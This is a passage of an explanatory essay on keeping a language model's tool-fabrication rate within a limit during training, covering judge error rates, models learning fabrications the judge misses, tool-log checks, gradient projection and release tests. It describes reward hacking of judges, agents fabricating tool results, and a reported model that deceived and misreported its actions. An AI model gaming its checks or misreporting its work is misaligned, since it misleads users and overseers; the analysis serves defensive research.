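They would also need to calculate the rate over the added prompts alone. If a tenth of all training prompts lacked a tool, a limit of 2% over the full set would allow the agent to fabricate on 20% of those prompts.

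The comparison would need runs with adjusted multipliers, runs with task reward alone, and runs with several fixed penalties, including one set to the multiplier's final value. Before any of these runs, it would help to teach the model to decline prompts for which it has no suitable tool, so that it starts within the fabrication limit.

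## Can a model meet the measured limit and still fabricate?

Yes. The training program has only the judge's verdicts to work with, so a constraint limits the share of responses that the judge flags. That share depends on how often the judge catches a fabrication (its detection rate) and how often it flags an honest response (its false-alarm rate):

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

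Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such errors in 1978, for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. A flagged rate of 2% then means a true fabrication rate of about 1.3%. If training shifts the model's fabrications to kinds that the judge catches only 20% of the time, the same flagged rate corresponds to a true rate of about 5.3%. The table shows both cases for 10,000 responses.

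| Detection rate | Fabrications | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 127 | 101 | 26 | 99 | 200 |
| 20% | 526 | 105 | 421 | 95 | 200 |

A drop in false alarms can also hide a rise in fabrication. If the model learned to write honest responses that the judge never flagged, the true fabrication rate could rise to 2.5% while the measured rate stayed within the limit, even if the judge still detected 80% of fabrications.

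### Why training favors what the judge misses

Suppose a fabrication earns a task reward of 1, an honest refusal earns 0, and the multiplier is 3. If the judge catches a fabrication 80% of the time, its expected score is 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4. If the judge catches it only 20% of the time, the expected score is 0.4. A refusal scores −0.03 because of false alarms. Training therefore makes fabrications that the judge usually catches rarer and those it usually misses more common. The same happens at any multiplier between about 1.3 and 5.3.

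As the model stops producing fabrications that the judge easily catches, the flagged rate falls. Once that rate is below the limit, the multiplier falls too, which increases the net reward for fabrications the judge usually misses. The multiplier rises again only when there are so many of these that the judge flags more than 2% of responses despite missing most of the fabrications. If the judge flags some kind of fabrication no more often than it flags honest responses, no multiplier will discourage it.

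This can happen without the model intending to deceive the judge, because training reinforces whichever sampled responses score well. But the model must occasionally produce fabrications that the judge misses, and those must earn the task reward. The 5.3% figure is illustrative, and a real shift might be smaller.

### What factuality training has shown

Models trained against factuality judges have often learned to satisfy the judge in unwanted ways. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long answers to factual questions. Their judge, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. Precision is the share of claims those results support.

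In an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The judge gave this answer a high score.

The table shows how the reward affected the answers, averaged over six benchmarks. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

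| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the best factuality figures but the least helpful answers. Adding a relevance check, in which another language model compared each answer with a reference answer, largely solved this problem but slightly reduced precision.

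Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of factuality training, including this one, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* On a common benchmark, none improved substantially on the untrained model. A method called FAITH, which trains on short questions, had the highest precision on biographies because its answers had shrunk to a sentence or less. The untrained model made 27.6 claims per biography, about 16 of them unsupported. The FAITH model made 0.6, of which 0.2 were unsupported, so it would easily meet a limit on unsupported claims per answer.

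Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward. The reward rose with the number of such claims, but training may not have added them, since filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision by about seven points and the trained model's by only four. Amatya and colleagues' run also used only a tenth as much training as the original.

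An agent could also get past a judge by attaching many citations to each claim. In the medical experiment, a claim counted as supported if any one of its cited search results supported it, so Chen, Zhang and Cai discouraged excessive searching to prevent this.

In these studies, models found answers that a judge scored too generously, but those answers were mostly evasive, padded or very short. The studies do not show that fabrications the judge misses increase while the flagged rate stays fixed. There is also evidence that a stricter reward helps. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a reward of 1 only if the whole output is factually correct, and 0 otherwise. This reduced hallucination in open-ended answers by 39.3% without harming instruction following, mathematics or coding, whereas rewards for partial correctness lowered quality. A constraint that scores each response 1 or 0 for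 fabrication has the same all-or-nothing form, although it still depends on the judge.

### How often judges are wrong

Two researchers in the reproduction study labeled 300 claims by hand, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. On an evenly split sample, this means VeriScore caught about 96% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 27% of supported ones. Under such a judge, a model could not keep flagged claims to 2% of its total, even if all its claims were supported. But it could meet a limit on flagged claims per answer by writing very little.

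A judge's accuracy also depends on the material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalog. Its error rate was 2.3% for MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. In the validation sample, its 8 false alarms partly offset its 16 misses, so the errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points. That helps a developer who only wants to estimate a rate, but in training each wrong verdict still rewards or punishes the wrong response.

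Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad responses changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but training can change those rates too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge's quality as its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is the denominator in the correction. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts made it look 13 points less accurate, and correcting both models with the same error rates made it look 33 points less accurate. The judge's error rates might also differ between a model's responses before and after training, so developers should measure them again on the trained model's responses.

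No correction can recover a signal that never reaches the training program. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human review found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. If a constraint took its cost from such a gate, the flagged rate would be zero and the multiplier would soon fall to zero.

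### What a tool log can settle

An agent writes its own final report, while the surrounding software logs the agent's tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses this distinction to compare the report with the log. Some fabrications contradict the log directly. Under a simple rule from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an agent's claim to have verified something counts as fabrication if the log contains no matching tool call.

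Even this check requires interpreting text, because a program must determine whether the reply claims a result. Gurram tested a rule that marks a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer reports a result or an action. A language-model judge agreed with 96.4% of the runs the rule marked, but the rule found only 66.3% of the runs the judge classified as fabricated. False positives are rare, but a model could learn to phrase its fabrications in ways the rule misses.

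Checking logs can also catch errors that judges miss when they read only the answer. Gurram replaced one argument of an agent's first tool call with a wrong value, such as a different city, and compared the results with normal runs of the same tasks. A program that checked the calls and their outputs measured a 22-percentage-point rise in the error rate. Three language models, judging by majority vote without the correct values, measured a rise of 2.5 points.

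A log is less useful when the call took place but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on tasks with files, databases and web services, and made the tools fail in nine ways. In one case, a tool returned only half of the rows in a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, which matched the log, but the right answer was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, although an agent with no sign that rows were missing has arguably made an honest mistake.

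They built a monitor that checks whether an answer's main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums and averages. It also uses a language model to review the agent's steps after an error and to check that the final answer addresses the question. The table shows the share of runs that ended in fabrication.

| Runs | No monitor | Final check by code only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
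| All tool failures | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Incomplete data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor also raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, so it did not simply make the agents give up. But it did little about incomplete data, which produced no error message to trigger it. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and its 118 vetoes blocked 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

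Other conclusions need judgment even when the log is complete. The factory agent concluded from an empty result that quality was excellent. A log would show the empty result, but a judge has to decide that it is no evidence of quality. In their survey of reasoning errors, Yu and colleagues separate claims that the available evidence supports, claims it fails to support, and claims it can't decide. A yes-or-no cost can't represent the third group. Counting undecidable claims as honest rewards the model for making its claims harder to check, while counting them as fabrications increases false alarms.

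A developer could set one limit on fabrications that contradict the log and another on unsupported conclusions. A judge could identify the first kind fairly reliably. The second limit would still be necessary, because an agent with only the first could make a pointless tool call and then misreport the result.

### Auditing the judge

A second judge not used in training can reveal a shift if it has different weaknesses. In the example where the true rate is 5.3%, a second judge that still caught 80% of the fabrications would flag 5.2% of responses, compared with 2% for the training judge. For this reason, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models as judges in training and evaluation.

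The second judge may miss the same errors as the first, especially if both rely on the same evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Two judges using the same search engine would not have revealed that difference. A developer who keeps adjusting training until the model passes the second judge is also optimizing against that judge, though more slowly.

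Human audits are most informative when they include responses that the judge passed. A random sample of 300 such responses would contain about one fabrication in the first row of the opening table and about 13 in the second. Even auditors who missed half of the fabrications would probably notice the difference.

Human auditors miss defects. In the coffee-ordering study, two annotators reviewed the same 80 conversations, and one found 15 defective while the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. Auditors also need the log. Gurram's three annotators could compare the answers only with descriptions of the tasks, and they often accepted plausible results from agents that had run no tool. Checking a long answer costs an estimated $4, which kept Chen, Kulikov and colleagues from validating their results with people.

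A developer can also leave a margin for judge error. If the judge catches 80% of fabrications and falsely flags 1% of other responses, it will flag 2.6% of responses when the true fabrication rate is 2%. To keep the true rate at 2% even if detection fell to 20%, the developer would have to limit the flagged rate to 1.4%, and most of those flags would then be false alarms. If detection stayed at 80%, this stricter limit would allow the agent to fabricate on only about 0.5% of prompts, and the agent would probably lose more capability than necessary.

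Such a small margin also requires precise knowledge of the false-alarm rate. Suppose people label 1,000 honest responses and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty in this false-alarm rate alone leaves the estimated true rate of 1.3% uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points either way. In one of their examples, about 200 labeled responses give a confidence interval ten points wide, far too wide to verify a 2% limit. Testing the model on a limited number of held-out prompts adds further sampling error.

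### Are penalties and preference pairs less exposed?

Penalties and preference pairs usually depend on the same judges. A fixed penalty of 3 favors hidden fabrications just as a multiplier of 3 does. With preference pairs, a judge that misses a fabrication may mark the response containing it as better. In the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, DPO raised precision to 67.8%, almost as high as their best reinforcement learning did, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's. This happened even though they had restricted the pairs to responses of similar length, because more factual responses tend to be shorter and DPO can learn to favor brevity. Amatya and colleagues found that preference methods and reinforcement learning performed similarly, and that the reward mattered more than the type of training.

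A constraint is more vulnerable than a fixed penalty when fabrications shift to kinds the judge misses, because the flagged rate falls and the multiplier falls with it, just when it should rise. In the example, a fixed penalty of 6 would still discourage both kinds, although it might also make the model too cautious. A fixed penalty of 3 would still encourage the hidden kind, whereas a rising multiplier would at least stop its growth once the flagged rate passed 2%.

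If preference pairs are collected once, before training, the model can't keep generating new responses and learning which ones get past the judge. Constrained training and reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty both allow this, so the added risk comes mainly from repeated optimization against the judge.

The constraint makes the dependence on the judge easier to see because, as Ramirez and colleagues argued, outsiders can check a stated rate but not a penalty weight. If auditors find a 5% fabrication rate where training held the flagged rate at 2%, the discrepancy must come from the judge or the choice of prompts.

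## Can the limit be carried through later rounds of training?

A model that meets a 2% fabrication limit may later be trained on mathematics and then on coding, without any prompts that call for a tool it doesn't have. Tool fabrication can still rise, as it did when Yin, Sha and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics. A limit measured on the mathematics prompts would not have detected the increase, because the model had no reason to invent tools there.

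Later rounds may also use methods other than reinforcement learning, such as training the model to imitate finished examples. The model then generates no responses during training for a judge to check. Yin and colleagues measured a no-tool rate of 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.3% for a model of the same size trained this way on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

### Separate prompts for reward and cost

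The developer therefore has to measure fabrication on prompts chosen for the purpose, here called check prompts, and mix some into every batch:

- maximize R(π), averaged over the task prompts
- subject to C(π) ≤ 0.02, averaged over the check prompts

This is still an ordinary CMDP. Suppose a tenth of all prompts are check prompts, which earn no reward, and the other prompts have zero cost. A 2% limit on the check prompts is equivalent to a 0.2% limit on the whole mixture, so the zero-duality-gap theorem still applies.

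This limit would not reduce an ideal policy's performance at mathematics, because such a policy could solve the problems and still decline the impossible requests. But a neural network uses the same parameters for both. If the multiplier has to stay well above zero, the likely reason is that the changes that improve the network's mathematics also make it fabricate.

The check set also needs some requests that a listed tool can handle, with a required minimum success rate on them. Otherwise, an agent that always refuses could pass.

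The added compute goes mainly to generating the extra responses. The table's figures are for a training step with 2,048 task responses, assuming a true fabrication rate of 2% and independent check responses.

| Check responses per step | Increase in responses | Standard error of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6% | 1.2 points |
| 512 | 25% | 0.6 points |
| 2,048 | 100% | 0.3 points |

Averaging 128 responses per step over ten steps reduces the error to 0.4 points, but the multiplier then adjusts more slowly. Computing time may increase less than the table suggests, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a mathematical solution.

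### Projecting each update

Researchers in continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks, have long worked on a similar problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task often makes a network worse at the old ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored some examples from each earlier task and required that the network's loss (its error score) on those examples not rise while it learned the next task.

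The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) uses gradients to predict whether a small update for a new task would raise the loss on stored examples from earlier tasks. If it would, GEM replaces the update with the closest one that would not.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Task reward rises fastest in the direction t = (3, 1), and fabrication falls fastest in the direction h = (−2, 1). The product t·h is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. It is negative, so a step along t would increase fabrication. The projected direction is:

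t′ = t − (t·h / h·h) h = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this formula to a user's fine-tuning task to protect a language model's earlier safety training. It then adds a small multiple of the safety direction. The table shows the effect of each update in the example, in units of the step size.

| Update | Direction | Change in reward | Change in fabrication |
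|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | (3, 1) | +10 | +5 |
| Projected | (1, 2) | +5 | 0 |
| Projected, plus 0.2 × h | (0.6, 2.2) | +4 | −1 |

Projection keeps half of the gain in reward here because the two directions are 135° apart. At 100° it would keep 97%, and at 180° it would keep none.

The projected direction is t plus 1 × h, which is also the direction a Lagrangian method would take with a multiplier of 1. Projection in effect calculates a new multiplier at every step, just large enough to stop fabrication from rising. But it has no target rate, so a model that starts at 1% stays near 1% even if the limit is 2%, and if errors let the rate drift up to 3%, projection alone will not bring it back. Adding a further multiple of h lowers the rate, so a developer could add one whenever the measured rate is over the limit.

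*NeuronGuard* (2026), another method for safe fine-tuning, reports that task and safety gradients conflict in a large fraction of training steps. When they do, it picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other, so that neither goal has priority. This is poorly suited to enforcing a limit, because whenever it trims the safety gradient, the task gradient keeps the part that increases unsafe behavior.

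Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, which the network had to recognize. After one pass through the data, GEM's average accuracy was 86%, compared with 53% for a network trained on the tasks in order without protection. As later tasks were learned, accuracy on earlier ones rose by an average of 5 points with GEM and fell by 8 in the unprotected network. With five passes per task, GEM lost 2 points on earlier tasks and the unprotected network lost 40. Training with GEM took 135 seconds instead of 11, mostly because GEM computes a gradient for every earlier task at every step. Protecting a single behavior would need only one extra gradient per step.

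For fabrication, the stored examples could be check prompts paired with honest refusals. Every example gives a gradient, whereas a group of sampled responses gives none when no response in it fabricates. But the loss measures how probable the stored refusals are on average, not how often the model fabricates. The model could start fabricating on a few prompts while improving enough on the others to keep the average steady. A developer would still have to sample responses to know the fabrication rate.

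### A multiplier for each earlier task

*Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023) uses multipliers instead of projection. Its method minimizes the loss on the new task while keeping the loss on each earlier task below a stated tolerance, with a separate multiplier for each tolerance. The tolerances serve as targets, which projection lacks, and the method can let the loss on an earlier task rise toward its tolerance if that helps with the new task.

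They tested it on images, speech commands and medical scans. Adjusting the multipliers worked better than giving the stored examples a fixed weight, and a projection method descended from GEM tended to do worse than training on stored examples. In some settings, though, no method clearly beat plain training on stored examples. A tolerance that was too tight could again make the multiplier grow indefinitely, and one that was too loose let the network forget more. Elenter and colleagues note that such constrained methods have mostly not been explored for large language models.

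They also used the multipliers to decide which data to store, dividing half of the memory equally among the tasks and the other half in proportion to the tasks' multipliers. A developer could divide check prompts the same way. Suppose the budget is 240 responses per step and the multipliers are 3 for missing tools, 1 for unsuitable tools and 0 for failed tools. The three sets would get 130, 70 and 40 responses. The equal half matters because a kind of fabrication that causes no trouble now may increase in a later round.

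### Projection in language models

In the two most detailed studies of projection on language models, the method protects general ability during safety training. Holding a fabrication limit requires the reverse, which is protecting the limit during capability training.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict the changes to each weight matrix in the model. If K holds the inputs that a matrix W receives on protected prompts, an update Δ with ΔK = 0 leaves its outputs unchanged:

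(W + Δ)K = WK

These updates lie in what the paper calls the null space of K. Few real updates meet this condition exactly, so the method also allows updates in directions where the protected inputs vary very little. Niu and colleagues built K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, then trained with a version of GRPO.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on the MATH problems went from 74.8% to 75.1%. In the same comparison, Safe RLHF, which uses a multiplier, raised the HarmBench figure to 32.3% and cut MATH accuracy to 44.6%. This is weak evidence against multipliers, because the two methods also used different rewards and amounts of data.

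When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe. Here the check prompts would be protected while capability is trained, so protecting more of them would leave less room for new capability. The condition also fixes the outputs on protected prompts, good or bad, whereas GEM lets them improve. A model that fabricates on 35% of the protected prompts would keep doing so, which is another reason to start within the limit.

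*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects gradients, as GEM does, but removes every component that would affect the protected loss, including those that would lower it. The method works with both training on worked examples and DPO, so it could cover rounds in which the model generates no responses. Safety training in those two stages cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 0.5% without projection and to 3.0% with it. Projection changed Qwen's safety scores little, but it lowered Llama3.1-8B's score on one safety test, WildChat, from 59.4 to 45.8.

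Sun and colleagues stress that the protection is only local. The protected directions change as the model changes, so the program has to recalculate them. In the DPO experiment, SimpleQA accuracy was 3.35% when the program recalculated them every five steps and 1.50% when it never did, slightly below the 1.57% without any projection. Accuracy also depended on which data was protected. Protecting only examples of helpfulness left it at 1.94%, while protecting only examples of truthfulness kept it at 3.17%. A developer who wants to preserve honest refusals should therefore protect examples of those refusals rather than examples of honesty or good behavior in general.

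Projection added less training time than mixing in general examples. Training on worked examples took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples added.

A developer can also avoid separate rounds by training for safety and capability together. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage that combines rewards for safety, values, knowledge and general tasks. The final model improved on its base model by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on general ones. The training had no stated limit, however, and the next round would raise the same problem.

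### Why a KL penalty is a blunt tool

The most common way to preserve earlier behavior is a KL penalty that uses the model from before the new round of training as the reference. It penalizes all change, including the improvement the round is meant to produce.

Suppose a model fabricates in 2% of its responses to a check prompt and solves a mathematics problem in 20% of its attempts. If we count only two outcomes per prompt, a rise in fabrication from 2% to 5% corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.016. A rise in success from 20% to 60% corresponds to 0.38, more than 20 times as much. A per-prompt cap on KL divergence tight enough to prevent the extra fabrication would let the success rate reach only 27.5%.

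Niu and colleagues found that GRPO without a KL penalty made their models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. Null-space projection kept most of the abilities and most of the safety gain. It was also faster on Qwen, taking 102 seconds per step compared with 129 for the penalty.

Another weakness of the usual KL penalty as a fabrication limit is that GRPO calculates it on responses to the training prompts. In a round of mathematics training, it limits how far the mathematical answers change and only indirectly affects how the model responds to requests for missing tools. A developer could calculate the penalty on the check prompts alone, which would leave the mathematical answers free to change. But the penalty would still discourage a drop in fabrication as well as a rise, and its weight would not correspond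 to any particular fabrication rate.

### Should the limit tighten as tasks get longer?

Later rounds often train agents on longer tasks, which changes what a limit means. The table assumes that fabrications at different steps are independent.

| Steps per run | Runs with a fabrication, at 2% per step | Rate per step that keeps runs at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.01% |

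Fabrications within a run are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that invents a result may build on it later. The developer should therefore measure the fabrication rate for whole runs directly instead of calculating it from the rate for single steps.

A fixed limit of fabrication in 2% of runs becomes about 50 times stricter per step as tasks grow from one step to 50. This is reasonable when one fabrication spoils the whole result, as a made-up figure in a financial model can, but less reasonable when a long run combines separate jobs. Five independent ten-step jobs, each with a 2% chance of fabrication, have a 9.6% chance of at least one fabrication among them. Applying the 2% limit to a single run that does all five would hold the agent to a higher standard only because the jobs were combined.

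Because the model may not be able to meet a stricter limit right away, a developer can lower the limit in stages, each time waiting until the model meets the current one. Longer tasks also create new ways to fabricate, such as misreporting work from an hour earlier, so the check set has to grow. Elenter and colleagues' approach would keep the old limits and add one for each new set, but they warn that additional constraints make the multipliers harder to optimize.

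### Enforcing the limit at release

A developer can instead leave the training algorithm alone and refuse to release a model that fails a test. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the release over concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. That is close to fabrication, although the tests covered much more.

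A release test applies to the exact model that users will get, however many rounds of training came before. It can use a judge that the model never trained against, and evidence that would be too slow or expensive to collect at every training step, such as human audits and tasks that last for hours. An abstention threshold that is reset after each round has some of the same advantages, but it can withhold individual answers, whereas a release test can only accept or reject the whole model.

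Unlike a constraint, a release test does not change what the model learns. In the SynTool experiment by Yin and colleagues, a test with a 2% limit would have rejected the model both before and after capability training, but would not have improved it. The developer also finds out that a model fails the test only after paying to train it.

Testing earlier reduces that waste. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring when a model enters internal use, before its public release. To control fabrication, a developer could test a checkpoint every few hundred steps and, if it fails, return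 to the last one that passed. Resuming with the same prompts and reward would probably lead to the same failure, so the developer would also have to change the training, for instance by adding check prompts with their own limit.
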